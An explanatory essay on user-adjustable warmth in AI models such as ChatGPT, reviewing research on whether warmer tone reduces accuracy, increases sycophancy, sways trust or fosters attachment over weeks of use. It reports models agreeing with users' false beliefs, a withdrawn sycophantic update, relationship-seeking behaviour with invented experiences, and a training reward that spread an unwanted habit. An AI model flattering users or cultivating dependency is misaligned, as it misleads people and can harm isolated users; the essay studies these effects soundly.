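# Should users be able to set how warm an AI assistant is, and who bears the consequences?

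## What is a warmth setting, and why do assistants have one?

A warmth setting lets a user make an AI assistant's replies warmer or more neutral across conversations. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has had one since December 2025. Users can set Warmth to More, Default or Less in the Personalization menu. Users who don't choose get Default.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the help page for the menu, has two sample answers to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. With More selected, the answer opens with "You've got this" and a reminder that a little preparation goes a long way. Its tips are to have a few strong stories, practise out loud and be curious about the team. With Less selected, the answer is a plain series of tasks: research the company, practise answers to common questions, collect relevant examples, bring questions about the role and confirm the logistics.

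Both samples are 26 words long. The warm one uses ten of its words for encouragement, and only the neutral one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics. The samples show how tone can take up room that content needs when an answer has to stay short. OpenAI describes the menu as a way to keep "the same capabilities" and adjust "the vibe", and two illustrations on a help page are not evidence against that.

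### Warmth and its neighbours

Warmth is how friendly, caring and well-meaning an assistant's replies seem. The definition leaves open whether the assistant actually cares or means well. Several other traits often appear in the same replies, and much of the argument about warmth settings depends on distinguishing them from warmth.

Enthusiasm is excitement and active interest. It differs from warmth: a good hospice nurse, for example, is warm but shows little enthusiasm. ChatGPT has a separate menu for enthusiasm, and in OpenAI's sample of an enthusiastic answer, ChatGPT begins with "Nice" and promises to make the applicant stand out.

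Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or good advice. If the applicant plans to skip the research and rely on charm, an answer that praises the plan is sycophantic, even if it is worded stiffly. A warm answer doesn't have to be sycophantic. In OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's preset styles, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The sample reply in the Friendly style is "Probably", followed by reassurance that overthinking is not a moral failing.

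Relationship-seeking is when an assistant tries to form a bond with the user, for example by simulating emotion, disclosing things about itself or showing signs of personal investment. An assistant would be doing this if it told the applicant it had been nervous for them all week.

People disagree about whether warmth and sycophancy can be separated in practice. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Axios's *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) said that the two "come from different behaviors in the model" and that the company can train and test them independently. But Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, classify sycophancy as one of the cues that lead users to perceive empathy. If they are right, some users will see agreement as kindness and find the assistant less warm when it stops agreeing with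 them.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the announcement of a model with a warmer default, compares its answers with those of the older GPT-5. In one example, a user has spilled coffee before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 was sympathetic and answered that most people "probably didn't think that", because people overestimate how much others notice. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered flatly that they didn't, and added that such moments make a person more likable. Neither model had any information about the meeting. OpenAI chose the example to show a more empathetic tone, but the newer answer also dropped the "probably", which changed the claim as well as the tone. The example proves little about warmth in general, because OpenAI selected it for display and the two models differ in more than tone.

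A second pair of responses is closer to relationship-seeking. Asked for relaxation tips, GPT-5 went straight to a list of techniques. GPT-5.1 Instant began with "I've got you, Ron" and a mention of everything Ron had going on lately. Such an opening depends on stored information about the user as well as on tone, which is one reason a tone menu controls only part of how personal an assistant feels.

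### Three ways to change a model's warmth

The simplest way to set an assistant's warmth is with a written instruction. Before the user's first message, the company inserts a system prompt, a text the user doesn't see, which might direct the model to be kind and friendly. This doesn't change the model itself, so two people can use the same model at the same time under different instructions.

Developers train a model by having it produce many replies, scoring them, and adjusting its internal numbers so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If warm replies score higher, the model becomes warmer for everyone who uses it, even without an instruction to be warm.

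The third method changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect these for many warm replies and many neutral ones, average each group, and subtract the neutral average from the warm one. The difference, v, is a steering vector, a direction in the activations that roughly corresponds to "warmer". During a conversation, software replaces the activations h at some layer with h + αv. A larger α gives warmer replies, a negative α gives cooler ones, and zero changes nothing. This method would suit a continuous slider, although too large an α tends to garble the text.

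ChatGPT's menu most plausibly works by giving the model written instructions. OpenAI's help page words the options as instructions to a model ("Sound more sincere and kind, with a friendly tone"). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a January 2026 change to ChatGPT's default personality under the heading "Personality System Prompt Update". OpenAI has also confirmed that at least one of its preset styles, Nerdy, ran on a system prompt.

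That confirmation came in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes a bug that also shows how training shaped the style alongside the instruction. OpenAI had rewarded its models in training for following the Nerdy style well, and the reward favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread beyond the style. As mentions rose in training under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, and some of the models' own outputs went back into later training data. OpenAI dropped the style in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, had the habit too.

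The goblin case matters for any setting of this kind, even though goblins are harmless and a verbal tic may spread more easily than something as diffuse as warmth. If a company trains its models to be warm for users who choose that setting, some of the warmth may also reach people who never chose it.

On its help page, OpenAI does not give the wording behind More and Less, provide any measure of how far apart they are, or say whether it trained for warmth as it did for nerdiness. Default also changes over time. According to its release notes, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026, then made the same model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. A user who chose More in December and kept it may have had three different degrees of warmth by mid-February.

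### How the control came about

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 to mixed reviews, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model gets a personality makeover and superior reasoning skills* (2025). It replaced GPT-4o, which many people had grown fond of, and they found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back and promised a friendlier GPT-5. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model, GPT-4o, for sycophancy.

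Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists ChatGPT's preset styles before GPT-5.1 as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. With GPT-5.1, on 12 November 2025, OpenAI made the default warmer, renamed Listener as Friendly and Robot as Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Each preset combines many traits. Friendly, for example, means light wit and an occasional clarifying question as well as warmth. So OpenAI also began testing, with a limited number of users, controls for single characteristics such as warmth or conciseness. ChatGPT could itself offer to change these preferences when a user kept asking for a certain tone.

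OpenAI added a warmth control to ChatGPT's settings on 19 December. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* both traced it to the outcry over GPT-5. TechRadar's writer would have preferred a slider to three fixed options.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Announcing the decision two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the users who had asked for GPT-4o's return preferred its conversational style and warmth. The company said that their feedback had shaped the new controls, and that it could retire the model now that those controls were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The setting is therefore partly a substitute for a product that some customers did not want to lose. It serves a commercial purpose as well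 as the one in the help page, because it lets OpenAI run one current model for everybody and still offer something to people who miss the old one.

Google has tested a similar control for the voice of its assistant, Gemini. In July 2026, TuttoAndroid's *Google vuole rendere la voce di Gemini più personale* (2026) reported that a test version of the Google app had options to set the voice's warmth, energy and formality to low, medium or high, and its speed to slow, normal or fast. Pal (2026) described the same test in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*. Google had not announced the feature. On 24 November, Keverenge and AssembleDebug's *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* (2026) still described users choosing from a list of ready-made voices, while Google worked on a way to design one from a written description. Apple has added controls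 for the pace and expressiveness of Siri's voice in iOS 27. A warmer voice can read out exactly the same words, so a voice control could in principle leave an answer's content unchanged, which a control over wording can't do.

ChatGPT now has menus for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting, and six preset styles besides the default. Users of any chatbot, including Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, can at least type a request for a kinder or drier tone. Such a request usually lasts only until the conversation ends, so it is not quite a warmth setting.

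### The case for letting users choose

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that no single personality can suit more than 800 million users, because some want direct, neutral answers and others want empathy and conversation. Simo preferred millions of versions of ChatGPT to a single version whose tone OpenAI chooses for everyone. According to the company's research, many people prefer a few guided choices to many settings, which is why OpenAI offers presets, while heavy users want finer control.

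Simo also argued against taking this too far. If she could fully edit her husband's traits, she wrote, she might consider making him always agree with her, but that would clearly be a bad idea because the best people in our lives also challenge us. OpenAI therefore had to decide what limits to set, and to favour long-term value over satisfaction in the moment. She also mentioned that some people might become attached to a model at the expense of their relationships or obligations, and called such cases extremely rare.

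The husband example is a slightly odd fit for a warmth setting, because Simo imagines editing how much he agrees, and a warmer husband need not agree more. Her example counts against a warmth control only if warmth and agreement rise together, which OpenAI denies. A critic, in *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* ("glazing" is slang for flattery), objected instead to the essay's title, saying that OpenAI offers something closer to "one size with an adjustable personality". That seems right, and OpenAI itself says the underlying abilities are the same under every style.

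The menu also doesn't quite match Simo's argument. She reported that most people need both empathy and directness, and want one assistant that shifts between them, with more empathy about health or relationships and more directness for search and copywriting. A warmth setting applies to every conversation alike, so it handles differences between people better than changes in what one person needs.

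Cao and colleagues found the same variation when they interviewed 21 American chatbot users in the summer of 2025, before the warmth control existed. One wanted validation when venting but thought a chatbot should stay neutral about a quarrel with her husband. Another valued empathy when asking how to cope with a father's death but found it a nuisance when it carried over into quick questions in the same chat. A third wanted a limit on empathy but could not tell where it should be.

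In October 2026, the researchers proposed a slider or a set of options running from no empathy to extensive engagement. A user could set it for a single session, save it for a particular context or make it a global default. Users who want empathy could also choose the kind, based on five components the interviewees had described: understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. A label in the chat window would show the current level. Empathy in this sense is broader than warmth, because it includes how well the assistant grasps a situation and how useful its help is. The researchers' motive also differs from Simo's. Almost all the interviewees reported telling an empathic chatbot more than they otherwise would have, and the researchers want assistants never to treat a request for more empathy as permission to ask for more secrets. They recruited only people who had already perceived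 empathy in a chatbot, and they present the design as something for others to test.

Two readers who commented on Simo's essay wanted very different things from an assistant. One described ChatGPT as something like a friend, said it had helped them get over psychological abuse, and hoped OpenAI would lean towards adult autonomy over paternalism. The other wanted consistency from tools and pushback from humans. A menu of settings might satisfy both readers, while a single default would disappoint one of them.

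People whom a warmer assistant could harm may also choose More. Axios warned that a friendlier ChatGPT could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people, and cited OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, send messages indicating potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate predates the warmth control and can't show that warmth caused the attachment. But lonely people have an obvious reason to want a warmer assistant, and may also be among those it is most likely to harm. Critics fear that the setting makes a harmful choice as easy as any other for some users, while defenders see it as a way to serve people whose needs differ.

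## Does a warmer setting change what the assistant says as well as how it sounds?

OpenAI says that its warmth menu leaves ChatGPT's capabilities the same. Even if that is true, a warmer setting could still change what the assistant tells people. A model may keep the ability to recall a drug's side effects when answering an exam question, but leave them out when an anxious user writes that the drug is surely harmless.

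On its help page, OpenAI also promises that answers will keep the same length and completeness on the Less setting, but it doesn't promise this for More. Neither description mentions accuracy, and the page has no test results for any setting. The evidence has to come from researchers who made other models warmer and counted their mistakes.

### Training five models to be warm

The most detailed test, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o and four models whose weights anyone can download: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The researchers took 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validating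 phrases, while keeping the meaning and factual accuracy the same. They compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals, then trained all five models on the warm versions.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers used a program that estimates how much better a text fits after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. The researchers then asked each model questions with known answers, before and after training, and let it reply freely, as it would in a chat.

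| Question set | What it tests | Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge, reworded as questions about a relative | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

The error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after allowing for differences between models and question sets. The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, so the relative increase was large, about 60% on average. The article's abstract gives the rise as 10 to 30 points, which is entirely above this average.

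The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web summary with the same title as the article, gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that it's a hoax, but a warm model might say it's fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points. When the user expressed deference to the model, it narrowed to 5.24. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. In another version the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 points higher than the originals'. This form of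 sycophancy is easy to count because the model has the right answer available and the user has suggested a wrong one.

At these averages, a warm model would give about 74 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than the original model. The difference would be about 119 if every question came with a sad remark, and about 110 if every question came with a false belief.

Those numbers can't be applied directly to ChatGPT with warmth set to More. The researchers retrained models from 2024, whereas ChatGPT's menu probably works through written instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues add that commercial developers may train more carefully, and that few real messages may combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. They also say the risk could be larger than they measured, because they trained on ordinary conversations and companion apps may train on far more intimate material.

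### Is warmth really the cause?

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested for this. On two standard benchmarks, one of broad knowledge and one of school mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most of them had therefore kept their general capabilities but still gave people more wrong answers in conversation.

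A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed the problem. OpenAI had a similar experience with the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. It wrote afterwards that its offline evaluations had generally looked good. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But when the researchers controlled for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate, so length accounts for less than half a point of the rise.

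In the most telling control, the researchers trained three of the five models to be cold, using the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. Afterward, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. If retraining on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have made more errors too. The control doesn't show which part of the style matters, because a cold rewrite is more direct as well as less warm, and directness may help accuracy.

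In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) objected in October that there was no control trained on the same kind of conversations with the tone unchanged. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. Training on the original replies hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. One model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, lost 27 points in mathematics and 14 in trivia after training on the original replies, compared with 23 and 5 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions, and conclude that warmth is not the root cause.

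This is a good reason to distrust any figure for warmth that comes from retraining small models without a neutral comparison. It is a weaker objection to the *Nature* result, because the cold models there trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and showed little harm. Shi and colleagues used roughly ten times as many conversations, on models about the size of the one Llama model that lost general knowledge in the earlier study. They also tested medical knowledge and truthfulness with multiple-choice questions, whereas the *Nature* team had the models answer freely. Their sycophancy test could detect almost no harm from warmth, because the three models resisted the user's view in only 3.7% to 6.4% of cases before any training.

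Their second experiment complicates their conclusion. They built a smaller training set matched to the subjects of the tests, and with it a uniformly warm tone lowered scores in mathematics and trivia little or not at all. But it lowered all three models' scores for honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points. This test checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when the situation pushes it to. With a tone fitted to the subject, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. In the first experiment, by contrast, warm rewrites did better on this measure than the untouched replies. Warmth seems to lower scores in some kinds of training and not in others, and no one has yet worked out which.

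Shi and colleagues also found no sign that warm training makes a model's performance drop more when users are upset. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions. Medical reasoning scores fell most, from 43% to 29%, in a Llama model with no extra training, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer. The warm version of the same model fell only from 53% to 49%. The *Nature* finding about sadness therefore needs to be replicated on newer models before anyone bases policy on it.

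### Asking for warmth

A user who selects More doesn't retrain the model. In the *Nature* study, the test closest to this kind of setting used a system prompt. The researchers gave three of the original models the same warmth instructions that had guided the rewriting. Errors could still rise, but the effects were smaller and varied more between models and tasks. Performance fell most when users stated false beliefs, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama. This result is much less alarming than the headline averages, and it deserves more weight in judging a warmth setting.

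Shi and colleagues also tested instructions, using the small Llama and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper relative of GPT-4o. They wrote four prompts ranging from minimal to extreme warmth, roughly like a menu with four settings. GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell at each step, from 91.5% to 84.6%. Its trivia score was 62.0% with the warmth prompt from the *Nature* study, compared with 73.2% with the minimal prompt.

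Llama behaved quite differently. The *Nature* prompt raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its medical reasoning score, from 43.4% to 21.7%. The mathematics score may have risen because a longer, more detailed prompt led the model to reason more carefully. A company therefore can't test a warm instruction on one model and assume that the result holds for its next.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts, its mathematics score stayed within about a point of the baseline and its trivia score was its best. OpenAI may already use a similar instruction for its More setting, in which case the model could lose almost no accuracy. If OpenAI only asks the model to be sincere, kind and friendly, these results give some reason to worry.

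### Can an assistant be warm without agreeing?

Warmth and sycophancy overlap inside at least one model, although OpenAI's position is that they come from different behaviours. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studied steering vectors for both traits in Llama 2, a model from 2023, and found that they pointed in similar directions. If the sycophancy vector has length one, adding α times that vector to the activations moves them by α towards sycophancy and also by α cos θ towards warmth, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. This side effect would disappear if the vectors were perpendicular.

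When the researchers steered the model away from sycophancy, its sycophancy score fell from 85% to 46%, and its warmth score fell from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding warmth back in the usual way raised the warmth score only to 30%. They then partly separated the two traits with a method that gives each its own coordinate, so that software can change one and hold the other constant. Warmth rose to 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5%.

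A user who selects More pushes the model in the other direction, towards warmth. When Ogasawara and colleagues did that, sycophancy barely changed, going from 85% to 84.5%. This result isn't very reassuring, because the model was already so sycophantic that it had little room to get worse.

Developers have met the same difficulty in training. Anthropic took real conversations in which an older Claude model may have been sycophantic and had newer models take over partway through. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributed the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. The test is deliberately hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they seem to have said already. In simulated conversations that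 the new models handled from the start, all three scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1.

Training can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships, and that the improvement spread to other subjects. That figure alone doesn't show whether the replies stayed as warm. OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025, with touches such as "Good question". It announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, but gave no figures.

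The best evidence on current models comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models in September, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Another model played a user who wrote five messages, pressing for a favoured answer or sharing something painful. An automated judge scored sycophancy and, separately, whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and left the user's decisions to the user. The second measure is narrower than warmth, but an assistant that does badly on it will usually seem cold.

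Pulipaka and colleagues tested models with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told them to put accuracy first. With the ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios and, with one exception, rarely cold. With the accuracy prompt, sycophancy in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. The accuracy prompt's neutral style caused part of this rise, but a shorter version that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four assistants worse at acknowledging users.

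A third prompt told the model both to hold its position under pressure and to recognise what the user had disclosed, with proportionate warmth. Gemini's sycophancy fell to 24.9% and Astra's to 8.2%, and neither became colder than it had been at the start. The accuracy prompt still produced less sycophancy, by 5 to 18 points across the four models that received both prompts. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the third prompt against their own scoring rules, so the results probably overstate how well the approach works. Still, they are fairly strong evidence that a developer can make a current model firmer than it was at the start and kinder than an accuracy instruction alone would make it, if the developer asks for both.

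They also found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. Most of the warmth experiments described here cover only one question and one reply, so they may miss much of what happens when a warm assistant and an insistent user keep talking. None of these researchers tested ChatGPT's menu itself. OpenAI could do so fairly easily by running the same questions and long conversations under More, Default and Less each time it releases a model, and publishing the error and sycophancy rates.

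### Do people believe a warm answer more?

A warmer tone might make people quicker to accept a mistake even if the content stays the same. Two experiments on this from May 2026, by the same three researchers, had different results.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six hard factual questions with four options each. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of its answers were wrong. About half the participants saw a neutral version. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could check the answers on the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

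Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, though the data are compatible with anything from a very small increase to an almost fourfold one. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked, or on how often they ended up with the right answer. Agreement with wrong answers can rise without reducing the number of right answers, because a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong suggestion could still choose one of two other wrong options. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it.

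Yazan and colleagues think warmth nudges people mainly when they are uncertain, such as after finding sources that contradict the chatbot. But the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large as the effect on agreement with wrong ones, and only just missed statistical significance. A simpler reading is that people sided with the warm chatbot somewhat more often whether it was right or wrong. If so, the harm from a warm tone depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

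The second experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) was set in a fictional city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended a budget for the project's risks, and 407 participants decided whether to approve it. Then an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated. Some participants got a warm version, with praise and emojis, some got explanations tied to their job or hobbies, and others got both or neither.

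The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the shift in people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The assistant with both warmth and personal explanations was about as persuasive as the plain one. Decisions hardly differed between groups. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust, although the study could have missed a small one.

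The second result is compatible with the first. The flood scenario had no correct answer and nothing at stake for participants, so it can't show whether warmth makes people more likely to accept a factual error. But the result is evidence against the idea that a friendly tone always makes an assistant more convincing. Praise and emojis may even have made this assistant seem less competent, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. Participants in both experiments also rated the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, so the comparisons were between a fairly warm assistant and a very warm one. That is closer to the choice between Default and More than to the effect of selecting Less.

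## What happens to people who talk to a warmer assistant for weeks?

The persuasion experiments took minutes, but someone who selects More may talk to a warm assistant every day for months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of what that does to a person. It followed people for four weeks as they talked to assistants that ranged from distant to very friendly. People became more attached to the friendly assistants while gradually enjoying them less. By the end, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to the distant ones.

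### A dial from −1 to +1

Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector for relationship-seeking. They trained it on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They then multiplied the vector by a number, λ, and added the result to the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, so a negative λ subtracted the vector.

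At λ = 0 the model behaves as Meta released it. At λ = +1 it openly seeks a relationship, and may joke or claim personal experiences. At λ = −1 it is formal and distant. In a preliminary test, 297 people rated conversations at different values of λ. Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the text stayed coherent. Those ratings drew on six scales, only one of which ran from "cold" to "warm". Raising λ in this trial therefore adds warmth along with several things that a warmth setting need not add, such as invented experiences.

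A written instruction would have been simpler, but users can override it during a conversation. The researchers simulated users who asked the assistant, midway through a conversation, to act like a close friend or like a tool. Models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. ChatGPT's menu probably relies on instructions, so its users can probably undo their setting more easily than the participants could.

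For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each person an assistant with one of five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to their assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether the conversations were about the person's emotional life or British policy debates, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

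Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. They help test whether an effect needs repeated exposure. However, people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so differences between the studies are weaker evidence than differences within either one.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually occur together, but a gambler, for example, can keep wanting to play long after it has stopped being fun.

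Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the assistant was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

The table gives average differences between people whose λ was above 0 and people whose λ was below 0.

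| Outcome | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Relying on it | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Desire for AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
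| Believing that AI is conscious | +4.93 |

Most of these differences are modest. Average separation distress was in the forties, so a six-point difference is noticeable across a population but would be hard to spot in one person.

In the first session, people found the friendlier assistants 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by session 20 the lead had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly assistants fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people getting to like an assistant that had seemed cold at first. Someone who tries More one evening and Less the next is comparing them when More has its biggest advantage.

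Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with higher λ. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the friendlier assistants. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human friendship, where the early excitement fades but understanding deepens. The contrast is fair, but most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose their assistant, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at finishing a month-long routine.

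The increased desire for future companionship did depend on repetition. A month after a single session, λ made no significant difference to it.

The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference in emotional health between people with positive and negative λ was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. Those ranges rule out more than a very small average effect. A month with a friendlier assistant did ordinary adults no measurable good or harm. It did lift their mood slightly more just after each conversation, but that benefit also shrank over the month.

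The subject of conversation mattered a little more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who argued about British policy. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debaters improved and the others did not change, so talking about feelings with an assistant may not have harmed people, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

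### The dependency profile

Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's liking and wanting of the assistant changed over time. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the assistant more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% came to like it less but want it more, which the researchers call the dependency profile.

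They then worked out a number needed to harm, which is how many people must have an exposure for one extra person to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a friendly assistant (λ above 0) instead of a distant one (λ below 0), one more showed the profile, or about 43 more per 1,000. The reported odds ratio was 1.28. Risks of roughly 25% with friendly assistants and 21% with distant ones would fit both figures, so most people who showed the profile with a friendly assistant would probably have shown it with a distant one too.

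The number falls to 11 when people who had both a friendly assistant and emotional conversations are compared with people who had a distant assistant and policy debates. That is about 91 more people per 1,000. It's the more worrying figure for companion apps and anyone who turns warmth up to talk about their troubles.

Neither figure compares More with Default, because the calculation leaves out the unsteered model (λ = 0), the trial's closest equivalent to a default. Moving from an ordinary assistant to a somewhat warmer one could have a much smaller effect than moving from a distant one to a friendly one.

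The profile also isn't a diagnosis, because it depends only on the direction of two trends. Someone whose enjoyment fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point has the profile, but someone who loves the assistant more each week and is miserable without it does not. The jump in distress in the final week would also have turned some people's trends upwards. The result is useful as an early sign that liking and wanting can separate, but it is very weak evidence of how many people would come to harm.

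### Why the warmest setting may not be the riskiest

Engagement, attachment, seeing the assistant as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked near λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues found this by fitting curves with terms in λ, λ² and λ³, which allow an effect to rise and then fall. They compare the pattern with the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. An assistant that displays a lot of emotion or claims a life of its own may put people off.

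A company worried about attachment might remove its warmest option. If that option is near λ = 1 and the next one down is near 0.5, users who preferred the warmest option would move to the level at which people in this trial became most attached. A limit on warmth has to be based on measurements of attachment at different levels, because the warmest level may not be the riskiest.

The effect of making an assistant warmer also depends on where it starts on the curve. Kirk and colleagues scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28. A modest increase in warmth from there reaches the peak, while a large one goes past it. Scores had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, so 2026 models may already be closer to the peak. OpenAI hasn't published where its More, Default and Less settings would fall on the curve.

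I wouldn't rely too heavily on the exact location of the peak, because the trial tested only five values of λ, with none between 0.5 and 1, and the curve is an average over people who didn't choose their setting. Someone who would choose the warmest setting may not be put off by it at all.

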